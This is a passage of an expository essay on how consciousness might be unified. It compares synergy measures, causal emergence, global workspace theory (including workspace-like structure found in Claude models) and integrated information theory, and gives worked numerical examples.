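Sas and colleagues averaged the fish results over six schools swimming in a tank. With all the corrections applied, the birds that did not avoid one another scored higher than those with moderate avoidance, which reversed the original ranking.

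Unlike the original Ψ, the corrected scores depend on a definition of redundancy. Sas and colleagues used the minimum rule, which is quick to compute. But suppose two unconnected lamps each stay as they are, and the feature is the full pattern of both. The pattern provides 2 bits of information about its own future, and each lamp contributes 1, so the original Ψ is correctly 0. The minimum rule treats the lamps' contributions as redundant because they are equal in size, even though each concerns a different lamp. The first correction then wrongly raises the score to 1 bit.

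The results for birds and fish may still be right, since their movements really are similar. However, Riedl and Rosas note that the minimum rule gives the largest redundancy that any valid definition allows. The first corrected scores are therefore the highest that any such definition would produce.

### Effective information

In 2013, Erik Hoel and colleagues introduced a different approach, which compares a detailed description of a system with one that groups some of its states together. Their measure, effective information, is meant to capture causation and not just prediction. The Intrinsic Perspective's *a primer on causal emergence* illustrates the difference with shops whose swimwear sales in June predict air-conditioner sales in July, although buying swimwear does not make anyone buy an air conditioner. Excluding such cases requires setting the supposed cause and seeing what follows.

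Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, gives this formula for a system with n states:

EI = (1/n) × the sum, over all states s, of D(next states after setting s ‖ average next states)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far one set of probabilities departs from another. The formula therefore gives how much, on average, the choice of present state changes the probabilities of the next state. It equals the mutual information between present and next states when someone sets the system to every state equally often.

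Suppose a system has four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C, it moves to A, B or C with equal probability. From D, it always stays in D. If someone starts the system in each state a quarter of the time, the four possible next states are equally likely, which means 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing that the system started in D removes all of this uncertainty, while knowing that it started in A, B or C leaves three equally likely next states, or about 1.58 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 1.19 bits.

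Now group A, B and C into one state. The grouped system has two states, and each always leads to itself.

| | Four separate states | A, B and C grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the next state | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Average uncertainty left after learning the present state | 1.19 bits | 0 bits |
| Effective information | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |

Hoel calls this gain causal emergence. The coarser description has fewer states, which tends to lower its effective information, but it is so much more reliable that the total rises. The gain is larger in his own example of a system with eight states, seven of which lead at random to one another. Its effective information is 0.55 bits before grouping and 1 bit after. As the number of these random states increases, the ungrouped figure approaches zero while the grouped figure stays at 1 bit.

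Grouping elements can raise effective information even in a fully deterministic network. In one such network of six AND gates, different states often lead to the same next state, and grouping the gates raises effective information from 2.43 to 3 bits.

In the four-state example, the gain depends on setting states equally often at both scales. At the larger scale, this means choosing the group half the time and D half the time, so A, B and C each occur only a sixth of the time. With these probabilities, the four separate states would also have 1 bit of effective information. If each separate state instead had a probability of a quarter, the grouped figure would fall to 0.81 bits. The two descriptions have the same effective information whenever the underlying probabilities are the same. Rosas and colleagues explain that, in general, grouping states cannot increase ordinary mutual information,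 so the gain has to come from changing the probabilities.

Hoel explains that a coarser description works like an error-correcting code. Noise limits how much information a telephone line can carry, and a good code uses signals that can be told apart despite the noise. Similarly, grouping A, B and C avoids distinctions that the system immediately loses. This explains why the coarser description is useful, but it also suggests that the detailed system already had the same capacity.

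### Causal Emergence 2.0

*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) revised the theory to rely less on equal probabilities and to deal with systems that work at several scales. The original version identified only the single scale with the most effective information. The new version scores each scale by its determinism, which is high when a state reliably leads to one particular next state, and its degeneracy, which is high when many states lead to the same next state. The score is determinism minus degeneracy, which equals effective information divided by the number of bits needed to specify a state. It runs from 0 to 1.

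The four separate states score 0.41, because their effective information is 0.81 bits out of a possible 2. Grouping only A and B raises the score to 0.58, and adding C to the group raises it to 1. Causal Emergence 2.0 attributes a gain of 0.17 to the first grouping and 0.42 to the second, and still attributes 0.41 to the original description. Hoel presents this division as an answer to Kim's exclusion argument, since no scale replaces the causal contribution of the others.

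The order in which one combines the states affects which groupings receive credit. Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, therefore extended the method to every possible grouping. They credit each grouping only with its gain over the best of the finer groupings it contains. Few groupings gain anything, and in one system with five states, for example, only five of the 52 possible groupings did.

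The versions give different results for the three lamps with constant parity. The lamps have eight patterns, four even and four odd, and each pattern leads at random to one with the same parity. Effective information is 1 bit for both the eight patterns and parity alone, so under the original version there is no causal emergence, even though Ψ is 1 bit. Hoel uses a system of this form to argue that the original version missed real cases. Under the new version, the score rises from a third for the eight patterns to 1 for parity alone.

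Parity scores higher because a larger proportion of its description makes a difference to what happens next. Both scales carry 1 bit of information about the future, but that is a third of the 3 bits needed to specify a pattern and all of the 1 bit needed to specify parity.

Causal emergence disappears when every state leads to exactly one next state and no two states lead to the same one. The detailed description already scores 1, so no grouping can improve on it. If the basic laws of physics work this way, a complete description of the universe would rule out causal emergence. Hoel replies that nearly all scientific models describe something smaller than the universe, with noise and outside influences. He also argues that causation would not apply to the whole universe, because nobody could intervene on it from outside. His reply implies that, unless nature is indeterministic, causal emergence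 depends partly on what a model leaves out.

### Whether the measures show causation or emergence

In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (2020), the philosopher Joe Dewhurst questions whether Hoel's measure of causal emergence is genuinely causal or genuinely emergent. He concludes that it supports only an epistemic kind of causal emergence, one that concerns what people can learn. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) summarises his point as a contrast between a better causal explanation and genuinely new causal powers. In the four-state system, grouping states makes the behaviour easier to explain but does not change it.

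The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a similar objection in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*. He repeats his remark that he could find little in an essay by Hoel that even a strict reductionist would reject. Reductionists already use higher-level descriptions to make predictions and give causal explanations.

Hoel agrees that the larger scale is fully reducible to the smaller one, but argues that it can still have stronger causal relationships. For example, many arrangements of the particles in a room would make a thermostat read 20°C, so the reading requires a particular temperature but not a particular arrangement. If being a cause means being sufficient and necessary for an effect, the temperature is the better cause. Dewhurst's distinction still matters for claims about the mind, because a property can be the better cause in this sense without adding anything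 to what the particles do.

The dispute over equal probabilities also continues. The 2023 survey reports the concern that no evidence favours them over other distributions. Hoel answers that each scale needs its own set of interventions, because otherwise judging how a light switch affects a bulb would mean weighting the switch's positions by the number of atoms involved. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) finds the effect with many other measures and several choices of probabilities. The one exception was overall effective information calculated with the probabilities that the system shows when left alone. Grouping cannot help in that comparison, so the results show that other measures behave differently but do not remove the original objection.

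Rosas and colleagues object that Hoel's measure, which sets every state equally often, counts transitions that the system may never make and requires exact knowledge of the system's rules. Hoel objects that their measure depends on how varied the data happen to be, whereas causation should not. Mediano and colleagues reply that their framework accepts data from either interventions or observation. The results can be causal if the probabilities come from suitable interventions, but are about prediction if they come from observation alone.

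Both approaches depend on how one divides the system. According to the 2023 survey, Hoel's original theory did not sufficiently restrict how states could be grouped, which can make its results ambiguous. Causal Emergence 2.0 discards groupings whose behaviour does not match the detailed system. Ψ depends on the choice of parts. One can describe the three lamps by giving the states of the first two and the parity of all three. This specifies the same eight patterns, but parity is now one of the parts. Its current value gives 1 bit of information about its next value, so Ψ falls from 1 to 0 even though the lamps have not changed.

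Mediano and colleagues regard this as a strength, because a theory about wholes and parts should give different results for different parts. That is reasonable for lamps, which are obvious physical units, but a brain's parts could be neurons, regions or the areas under each electrode, and the result may differ for each. Anyone who uses Ψ to argue that a brain has something beyond its modules needs an independent reason for treating those modules as the parts.

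### Claims of emergence in AI

Researchers also call AI systems emergent when a model gains an unexpected ability or a group of models outperforms its members. Riedl and Rosas propose a common standard for such claims, under which a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about an outcome relevant to the task. They want claims about different systems to be comparable and open to refutation.

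Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues studied attention heads, the components of language models that move information between positions in a text. The middle layers of several models had more synergy between heads, while the early and late layers had more redundancy. This pattern was absent before training. Disabling the synergistic heads harmed performance on complex tasks more than disabling the redundant ones.

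Riedl also tested groups of ten language-model agents. Each agent proposed a number, and the group tried to make the sum match a hidden target. The only feedback was whether the total was too high or too low. Tests of synergy, including Ψ, gave results above zero. But neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted how well a group performed. Groups succeeded when their members both pursued the same goal and took different roles.

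In a third study, people working with an AI improved on questions that the AI could not answer alone. Riedl and Rosas interpret this as synergy. They count it as synergy, and therefore as emergence, even when the AI only prompts someone to recall what they already know, because the answer appears only when both are involved.

Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that their theory does not determine which parts, outcome, timescale or definition of redundancy to use. The study of attention heads examined them only in pairs, because the full calculation is intractable for six or more sources. Analyzing pairs can miss synergy among larger groups, as with the three lamps, where no pair carries any information about its own next states.

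### What a positive score leaves open

The three lamps get a positive Ψ, but nobody thinks they are conscious. A positive score alone therefore does not show that a system has experience, or that any experiences in it are unified. Synergy means that some information is available only from several parts together, but this doesn't imply that there is something it is like to have the parts' contents together.

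Synergy is more closely connected with functional unity. A person who can report that they see a book and feel an ache must have some process that depends on both pieces of information, and such a process can be synergistic. But a single AND gate's output also depends on both of its inputs. Synergy can therefore help describe how modules cooperate, but it is too common to distinguish a brain from much simpler devices.

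Rosas and colleagues hope that their measure will help explain how the mind arises from matter. They found a positive Ψ for movement-related activity in a macaque's cortex, and they conjecture that patterns of thought might follow laws of their own, as gliders do. Confirming this conjecture would not by itself show whether those patterns come with experience. To learn that, researchers would need a theory that specifies which parts, features and timescales matter, and explains why synergy in a brain should come with experience when synergy in three lamps does not.

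## Unity through broadcast between modules

Global workspace theory specifies which interactions between modules matter for consciousness. According to the theory, specialised modules work mostly separately and unconsciously. A person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared channel, the global workspace, that makes it available to many modules.

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the global workspace theory of cognition in 1988, using the image of actors on a stage. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later worked out how neurons might implement it. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes the workspace as a network of neurons with long fibres that reach across the cortex. These neurons are most common in the prefrontal, parietal and higher temporal regions. Together they strengthen one representation,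 keep it active and share it.

### The path of a faint sound

Suppose that a phone rings faintly indoors while someone is reading in the garden. On the neuronal version of the theory, the sound can pass through five stages:

1. Local processing: auditory circuits register the pitch and rhythm of the sound. Other circuits are recognising words on the page and keeping the reader upright. None of this requires awareness.
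2. Competition: the workspace can hold only one representation at a time, so the sound competes with the story. The outcome depends on the strength of the signal and on the reader's attention.
3. Ignition: if the signal crosses a threshold, brain activity suddenly amplifies itself about 250 milliseconds after the sound. It settles into a sustained state across the prefrontal cortex and many other regions, and the auditory circuits that first registered the sound become more active too.
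4. Broadcast: the long-range neurons make the same information available to all the receiving modules.
5. Use: the reader can say "That's the phone", remember that a friend promised to call, and plan a route to the door.

If the signal stays below the threshold, it causes only a brief wave of activity in the auditory circuits, and the reader does not notice the phone.

Ignition is an all-or-none event. Dehaene and Naccache cite a 2021 experiment by Claire Sergent and colleagues in which identical stimuli, presented at the threshold, produced two distinct groups of brain responses. If awareness grew smoothly with the signal, most responses should have fallen in the middle. Evidence for limited capacity comes from people who, while busy with one task, fail to see a person in a gorilla suit or perceive a second stimulus hundreds of milliseconds late. Dehaene and Naccache consider these signatures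 well established, although the Cogitate experiment, a large test of rival theories, did not find all the ignition that the theory predicts.

These findings mostly concern when information becomes available for use. A critic could accept them and still hold that a faint experience of the sound begins earlier, in the auditory circuits, and that ignition only makes it reportable.

### Selection and a shared channel

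A workspace would explain much of functional unity. Once information about the ringing phone enters the workspace, the circuits for speech, memory and movement all have it. Without a workspace, the reader's speech circuits might respond to the story while the movement circuits respond to the phone.

The modules act on the same information because something selects it and a shared channel then delivers it to all of them. Linking each of four modules directly to the other three takes twelve one-way links, but linking each to and from a shared channel takes eight. With 100 modules, the numbers are 9,900 and 200. Without selection, neither full wiring nor a channel that carried every signal at once would be enough, because the modules could still respond to different things. The brain's workspace does need many long-range fibres, but the modules can remain largely separate. If a brain had two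 workspaces, selection in each would coordinate only the modules that workspace served.

The limit of one representation at a time seems to conflict with ordinary experience, in which a reader can be aware of a page, birdsong and an aching shoulder all at once. A single representation may cover the whole scene. Alternatively, the contents may be broadcast one after another, and seem to be present together because each becomes available as soon as the reader checks for it. If the first answer is right, something else has to combine the contents into one representation, because broadcasting a representation to many modules does not combine them.

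### From availability to experience

To explain phenomenal unity, the theory also needs the premises that people experience whatever is in the workspace and that they experience its contents together. Neither premise follows from the wiring or the timing of ignition.

Dehaene and Naccache reply that there is nothing further to explain. They hold that being conscious of information is having it enter the workspace, "nothing more, nothing less". They expect the hard problem to disappear once scientists understand the brain's processing of conscious information in enough detail. In their view, intuitions about what an experience is like often conceal a leftover belief in dualism or in a special ingredient of living things. They also take seriously the possibility that human consciousness is a kind of "user illusion", the brain's fallible model of itself.

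This reply draws on both functionalism, with availability as the relevant function, and illusionism. On either view, functional unity is the only unity that needs explaining. Cases like Sperling's experiment are a problem for the reply. Bayne and Chalmers think that viewers in that experiment experienced the whole grid of letters, although they could report only part of it. A defender of the workspace would have to say that the viewers were conscious only of what had entered the workspace, which might have been one row of letters and a general impression of the rest.

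Predicting that the hard problem will dissipate does not refute the argument from structure and function. Someone who agrees with Chalmers could accept all five stages and add a psychophysical law by which broadcast information comes with experience. Both sides would then predict the same brain activity and reports, so further experiments on ignition could not decide between them.

### A synergistic workspace in the brain

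In *A Synergistic Workspace for Human Consciousness Revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition*, Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2024) distinguished combining information from broadcasting it and looked for signs of each in brain scans. They reasoned that regions that combine information from different modules should show synergy, while regions that broadcast it should show redundancy, because many modules receive copies of the same information.

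Luppi and colleagues began with functional MRI scans of 100 people at rest. Functional MRI detects changes in blood oxygen, which reflect neural activity indirectly and slowly. The researchers divided the brain into 454 regions, which gives about 103,000 pairs. For each pair, they calculated how well the two regions' past activity predicted their future activity, and how much of that predictive information was synergistic or redundant. They classified regions with a high proportion of synergy as the workspace.

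They then sorted the workspace regions by how widely their interactions spread across eight modules (seven known brain networks and a group of structures below the cortex). A region was a gateway if its synergistic interactions ranked higher for spread than its redundant ones, and a broadcaster if the reverse was true. The gateways were mainly in the default mode network, which contributes to memories of one's past and thoughts about oneself. The broadcasters were mainly in the executive control network, especially the lateral prefrontal cortex, which workspace theorists had already identified as a major broadcaster.

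To study loss of consciousness, Luppi and colleagues used scans of 15 volunteers before, during and after propofol anaesthesia, and of 22 patients with chronic disorders of consciousness after severe brain injury. They measured the integrated information between each pair of regions, meaning the information the pair's past carries about its future beyond what the two regions carry separately. Connections between gateways at the front and back of the default mode network weakened both under anaesthesia and in the patients, and returned to normal when the volunteers woke up. Other connections strengthened, including some in the lateral prefrontal cortex, but these increases varied with the method of analysis.

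On this evidence, the unconscious brain has more trouble combining information than broadcasting it. This result is compatible with workspace theory, since a brain must assemble a representation before broadcasting it. But it gives little support to the claim that broadcasting is the decisive step.

In the assessment it published with the study, eLife called the evidence convincing but noted that the study relies on a single analysis tool and could explain its concepts, methods and results more clearly. The results also depended heavily on the choice of measure. An older version of integrated information, which subtracts redundancy much as the uncorrected Ψ does, showed no shared decreases, only increases. Luppi and colleagues also point out that they measured integration between pairs of regions, not across the whole brain.

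The study has two further limits as evidence about unity. First, the volunteers were resting in a scanner, so nobody observed a particular piece of information entering the workspace and spreading. "Broadcaster" is an interpretation of statistical redundancy, which regions can also share because they receive the same input. Second, the study compared people who were conscious with people who were not. Anaesthesia presumably removes both experience and its unity, so the comparison cannot separate what makes experience unified from what makes it occur.

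### Workspaces by design

Lenore and Manuel Blum's Conscious Turing Machine is a formal model of computation based on Baars's theory. It can have up to ten million processors, but its short-term memory holds only one chunk of information at a time. Chunks compete for that place through a branching tree, like players in a knockout tournament, with no central controller to choose the winner. The winning chunk then goes to every processor at once.

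Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CTM-AI*, built a working version with the Blums. Its processors include language models, models that handle images and sound, and tools such as web search. Each processor produces a short report and scores it:

Score = relevance + confidence + 0.2 × surprise

Fewer than ten processors are usually active, so Yu and colleagues replaced the tournament with one random draw that favours high scores. Suppose the system has to judge whether a speaker in a video is being sarcastic. The audio processor rates its report 0.9 for relevance, 0.8 for confidence and 0.5 for surprise, for a combined score of 1.8. The text processor's report scores 1.3. With only these two reports and the standard exponential weighting, the audio report wins about 62% of the time. If the winning score is above a set threshold, the report becomes the system's answer. Otherwise, every processor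 adds the report to its memory and the cycle starts again.

After a broadcast, the winning processor also forms direct links with others that scored well. Linked processors exchange queries and answers without using the workspace. Yu and colleagues call this communication unconscious, but say it produces synergistic information that no processor could produce alone. So the step in their system that most resembles the popular idea of emergence happens outside the part they call conscious.

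The system reached about 72% accuracy on tests of sarcasm and humour detection, ahead of the systems it was compared with. It also improved results by more than ten percentage points on tests of tool use and web navigation. These results are evidence that competition, broadcast and direct links can coordinate specialised programs, but not that the system has experience, because the winning chunk is "conscious" only by the model's definition.

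Michaël Gillon's *A Modular Theory of Subjective Consciousness for Natural and Artificial Minds* proposes the Modular Consciousness Theory, which gives more weight to combining information than to choosing a winner. A filter first selects signals from the senses, memory and decision-making. One module arranges them into a story, another generalises and makes predictions, and an integration module combines the results into a single packet. The system then rates the packet on qualities such as coherence and emotional importance, and sends it to the modules for memory, decisions and readiness to act. According to the theory, higher ratings go with more intense experience, and a system whose ratings are all zero is unconscious.

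Such a packet could include the phone, the page and the ache, making them available together. Gillon does not claim to solve the hard problem, and the link between the ratings and felt intensity is a hypothesis. The theory is a blueprint with some testable predictions, such as that people form stronger memories under stress. Confirming that prediction would show that some states influence memory more than others, but not that the ratings measure how intense those states feel.

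### Workspace structure in language models

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports finding a workspace that nobody designed in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and the activity in each layer is a long list of numbers. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change in this activity would affect the model's chances of producing each word in its vocabulary, either immediately or later. They averaged these effects over 1,000 texts to get, for each word, a pattern of activity that makes the model more disposed to produce it. They call the states that combine a small number of these patterns the J-space. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in a layer's activity.

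Gurnee and colleagues had selected these patterns only for their connection with verbal report, but the patterns also affected reasoning. For example, to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model first has to work out that the animal is a spider. When they replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar replacements succeeded in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5. In another test, they split the model's representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space and the much larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part usually changed what the model reported, while swapping the outside part did so in only 5% of trials.

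To test for broadcast, researchers made the same replacement in prompts that used a concept in different ways. When they replaced the model's representation of "France" with that of "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the model's top answer was correct for the new item in 76 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the change. Many kinds of processing can therefore use the same representation, but not reliably for every concept.

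Other processing did not depend on the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "Spanish" pattern for "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. This resembles the theory's division between flexible conscious processing and automatic unconscious processing.

They also looked for ignition by feeding the model mixtures of two country names. In the early layers, the activity reflected the proportions of the mixture. From about a third of the way through the model, it switched sharply from one country to the other. The J-space also had limited capacity. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at a time, and one or two in any single layer.

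Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark, but they do not think the paper has fully demonstrated ignition. They note that the brain keeps information in its workspace active through loops, whereas a language model processes each word in a single pass through its layers. The model can continue a line of thought only by producing words and reading them back, or by drawing on its record of earlier text. Anthropic invited their commentary and changed some of its analyses in response. In the same collection, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the findings on another model.

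Gurnee and colleagues did not show that the rest of the model consists of separate specialised modules. If their interpretation is right, a system can have a shared channel without clearly having modules for it to unite. The channel "emerged" in one ordinary sense, because training produced it without anyone building it in, but that does not settle whether it comes with experience.

When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest J-space patterns in some layers, the model described its own processing in more mechanical language, with fewer references to feelings and sensations. Its description of a person opening a letter from someone they had not heard from in years changed in the same way. The J-space therefore helps the model write about experience in general, so the change in its self-descriptions is not evidence that it had an experience and lost it. Gurnee and colleagues take no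 position on whether the model has experiences.

How much the finding matters for that question depends on which theory of consciousness is right. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) sorts theories by the level of description they treat as critical. A workspace in a language model counts in favour of consciousness if the right computations are enough, but it counts for much less if the causal structure of the physical machine is what matters, because very different hardware can run the same computation. In the paper's illustrative assessments, the probability that current language models are capable of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how the researchers weighted each level and read the evidence. They stress that these figures show how much the answer depends on one's assumptions, and are not an estimate of the true probability.

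## Unity through causal integration

Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues, explains unity by the effects that a system's parts have on one another. It differs from workspace theory, which appeals to the information that modules receive from a shared channel. According to IIT, a set of neurons or other units has a single experience only if cutting it anywhere would weaken its power to affect itself and no overlapping set is more integrated.

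The theory starts with experience rather than the brain. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* lists five properties that every conceivable experience is supposed to have: it exists for whoever has it, is specific, is one whole, has definite borders, and has an internal structure. Tononi and his colleagues translate each property into a requirement on physical systems. They consider unity undeniable because anyone who tries to imagine an experience that is not unified ends up imagining two unified experiences. But this argument concerns how to count experiences and does not establish whether a particular brain has one or several, so the theory needs a way to calculate the answer.

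### Calculating φs

IIT applies to a system in a particular state, such as three neurons of which two are firing. The calculation requires the probability that each possible state leads to each other state. As with effective information, these probabilities come from setting the system to every state and seeing what follows. There are six steps:

1. Choose a candidate set of units, and hold everything outside it fixed in its current state.
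2. Find the effect that the set specifies, which is the next state whose probability it raises most above chance, with a penalty if the outcome is uncertain. Find the cause, a previous state, in a similar way.
3. Divide the set into two or more parts. Cut each part's inputs, outputs or both by replacing the signals with random noise.
4. Work out how much the cut weakens the set's hold on its effect and on its cause, and keep the smaller figure.
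5. Try every possible cut to find the weakest link. The loss at that cut is the system integrated information, φs.
6. Compare φs with that of every overlapping set. The set with the highest value is a complex. Remove its units and repeat the search among the rest.

For the effect, the formula in step 4 is:

φe = p(e | s) × log₂ [ p(e | s) ÷ p_cut(e | s) ]

Here s is the current state and e is the effect found in step 2. p(e | s) is the probability that s leads to e when the connections are intact, and p_cut(e | s) is the same probability after the cut. If the cut makes no difference, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The factor p(e | s) in front of the logarithm lowers the score of unreliable systems. For example, if a cut reduces the probability from 0.8 to 0.2, φe is 0.8 × log₂ 4 = 1.6. If it reduces the probability from 0.4 to 0.1, the ratio is still 4 but φe is only 0.8. The unit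 is the intrinsic bit, or ibit.

The weakest link in step 5 is the cut with the smallest loss relative to the number of connections it could sever. Without this adjustment, cutting off a single unit would often look like the weakest link only because it severs few connections.

Suppose there are two pairs of lamps, and all four lamps are on. In the first pair, each lamp copies the other's last state, while in the second, each lamp copies its own. All four will stay on forever, so nobody could tell the pairs apart by watching.

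| | Each copies the other | Each copies itself |
|---|---|---|
| Next state | Both on | Both on |
| Probability of that state, uncut | 1 | 1 |
| Probability after cutting the lamps apart | 1/4 | 1 |
| φs | 2 ibits | 0 |

In the first pair, cutting both links leaves each lamp with an even chance of being on, so φe is 1 × log₂ 4 = 2 ibits. Cutting only one link loses 1 ibit. The loss per connection is the same for both cuts, and under IIT such ties are resolved by using the cut with the larger total loss. In the second pair, the lamps have no links between them, so according to IIT they are not one system, however reliably both stay on.

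The cuts have a direction because influence has to run both ways for φs to be positive. If the first lamp copied itself and the second copied the first, cutting the second lamp's outputs would change nothing, and φs would again be zero. For the same reason, the one-way wiring of sight, hearing, touch and memory described earlier has a φs of zero as a whole, as do the two separate pairs, while the ring can have a positive φs.

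### Fault lines

A system can also be fully connected but weakly integrated. In *System Integrated Information* (2022), Marshall, Grasso and colleagues compared three systems of four noisy units each. Every unit receives input from itself and the other three units in its system, and the strengths of its inputs add up to 1. The systems differ only in how they distribute that strength among the inputs.

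| Arrangement | φs (ibits) | Share of the system's intrinsic information lost at the weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| Strong links in a ring, weaker links elsewhere | 0.3393 | 48.1% |
| Two strongly linked pairs, weak links between them | 0.1477 | 21.2% |
| Three strongly linked units, one loosely attached | 0.0628 | 10.0% |

Intrinsic information measures how strongly a system specifies its cause and effect before any cut. The second and third systems have what Marshall and colleagues call fault lines, places where a cut makes little difference. The systems all have the same number of links, but their φs varies more than fivefold.

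Another example, a network of eight units, shows how the search for complexes works. Five of the units have strong links in a loop. If we start with one of them and add the next three in turn, φs stays low because there is always a weak place to cut. It rises sharply when the fifth unit closes the loop, then falls if we add any of the other three units. The network divides into three complexes, one with five units, one with two, and a single unit that strongly influences itself.

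*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* gives an example of six units in three weakly linked modules, which split into three complexes. If a brain's modules were arranged like this, IIT would imply that the brain had several small experiences instead of a single unified one. In another example, one unit is a hub that exchanges signals with the other five, much as a shared channel would. The largest complex in this network has only two units, because so many different states pass through the hub that the network's past and future are hard to infer from its current state. The network is small and noisy, and a hub in a brain might behave differently, but the example shows that wiring suited to broadcast need not be suited to integration in IIT's sense.

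### An identity instead of emergence

According to IIT, an experience is identical to the cause–effect structure of a complex, which consists of all the causes and effects that the complex's subsets specify and the ways these overlap. The features of the experience should correspond one-to-one to features of the structure. On this view, experience is a certain kind of connectedness rather than something that connected modules give rise to.

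In *What is IIT?*, the philosopher Adam Pautz (2018) describes IIT as the kind of simple theory linking consciousness to the physical world that both reductionists and emergentists need. An emergentist could accept all of IIT's calculations and treat the link as a psychophysical law of the kind Chalmers proposes. Calling the link an identity does not by itself explain why a cause–effect structure should feel like anything. Proponents defend the identity as the best explanation of what experience is like, so its support depends on how well it accounts for particular experiences, such as the way space seems extended.

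IIT also gives an unusual reason for thinking that no part of a conscious system has the experience. Under the rule in step 6, which IIT's proponents call exclusion, no set that overlaps a complex and has a lower φs has experience. A module inside a larger complex therefore has no experience of its own, even if it is highly integrated. However, on this theory, the same module could be a complex, and so have its own experience, if it were disconnected from the others.

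Exclusion rules out larger sets as well. Tononi and his colleagues think the main complex in the human brain is probably mostly in the posterior cortex, the back part of the brain's outer layer. If so, the whole brain does not have the experience, even though it is integrated and signals travel throughout it. Exclusion also applies to the size of the units. Neurons, groups of neurons and whole regions are all candidates, and the right size is the one that gives the highest φs. In principle this determines what the parts are, whereas researchers using Ψ must choose them.

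### φs, Φ and dense wiring

φs determines which sets of units are conscious. A second quantity, Φ, is supposed to measure how much consciousness a complex has. To calculate it, one looks inside the complex for distinctions and relations. A distinction is a subset of units that specifies a cause and an effect in a way that its own parts cannot account for. A relation is an overlap between distinctions that specify the same state for the same units. Each distinction and relation has its own integrated information, and Φ is the sum.

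φs and Φ can differ greatly. A ring of six units that each copy the previous one has a φs of 1.74 ibits and a Φ of 7.65. Its Φ is low because only the individual units form distinctions. A more varied lattice of six units has 24 distinctions, more than 600,000 relations and a Φ of 6,747.

A high Φ does not require dense connections, as Mayeux (2026) proves in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, a preprint from October. Mayeux arranged units in a ring. However large the ring, each unit reads only three units, itself and the next two clockwise, and turns on if an odd number of them are on.

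Mayeux proves two results for rings of eight or more units, provided the number of units is not divisible by three. The first is that the whole ring is a complex in every state. In these rings, the loss from a cut can be found by counting the units that lose an input. At least four units do so at the weakest link of the whole ring, so its φs is at least 4. Removing even one unit leaves a gap, and a cut beside the gap can split the rest in half while depriving only one unit of an input. This keeps φs below 4 for every smaller set.

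The second result concerns Φ when all the units are on. For a ring of N units:

Φ ≥ 2^⌊N²/8⌋ × 2^(−N) ÷ 2N − 1

The brackets around N²/8 mean rounding down. With 20 units, the first exponent is 50, so Φ is at least 2³⁰ ÷ 40 − 1, or about 2.68 × 10⁷. With 40 units, it is at least 1.8 × 10⁴⁶. Φ grows this quickly because every stretch of three or more neighbouring units is a distinction, and every group of distinctions that share a unit adds a relation. The proof uses 81 stretches that all contain the same unit of the 20-unit ring, and these stretches can be grouped in about 2⁸¹ ways.

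A ring of 20 has 40 links between different units out of a possible 380, about 11%, so a very high Φ does not require dense wiring. Marshall and colleagues' fully connected systems show that dense wiring does not guarantee a high φs either. The important factors are whether the links leave a place where a cut would make little difference, and how many subsets have causes and effects of their own.

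Mayeux checked both proofs with Lean, a program that accepts a theorem only if every step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic. Language-model assistants wrote much of the formal proof, but because of this check, the result doesn't depend on trusting them. People still have to judge whether the formal definitions match IIT as its authors intend it. For instance, Mayeux gives single units a φs of zero, while Marshall and colleagues found a single-unit complex with a φs of 0.49. This difference would not affect the result, since one on–off unit cannot score above 1.

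The proof also assumes that the ring is isolated. If the ring were connected to other units, it would need a new comparison with the sets that include them. No amount of checking could show that Φ measures consciousness, but if it does, a very simple circuit has a great deal of it.

### Conscious grids

Aaronson objected in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014) that simple networks can have arbitrarily high integrated information. His main example was the expander graph, a network that has few links per unit but can't be divided into large parts without cutting many of them. Computer scientists use such graphs in tasks such as error correction, and nobody thinks an error-correcting code has rich experiences. But a large enough expander graph would have more integrated information than a human brain.

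According to Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Tononi accepted IIT's implication that a large expander graph of exclusive-or gates would be conscious, and added that a flat square grid would be too. Aaronson estimates that a grid of n gates would have integrated information of about √n. They were discussing earlier versions of the measure, but Mayeux's ring, which is also built from exclusive-or rules, shows that the current version has the same kind of consequence.

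In *Integrated Information Theory*, a reply to another defender of IIT, Aaronson says that he would not object to panpsychism as such, only to the "seemingly arbitrary and selective" form it takes in the theory. Under IIT, a feed-forward network has no unified experience, whatever it can do, while a grid that does nothing useful has more experience than a person.

Defenders reply that intuitions about grids are not evidence. A theory has to be tested on humans, they say, because humans can report their experience, and if it succeeds there, we should accept what it implies about other systems. They also think that the posterior cortex contains such grids and that these account for the experience of space, so a grid might experience something like empty space. This position is consistent, but it makes the case for conscious grids depend entirely on how well IIT explains the human evidence.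 If a rival theory explains that evidence equally well without implying conscious grids, that is a good reason to prefer it.

### The unfolding argument

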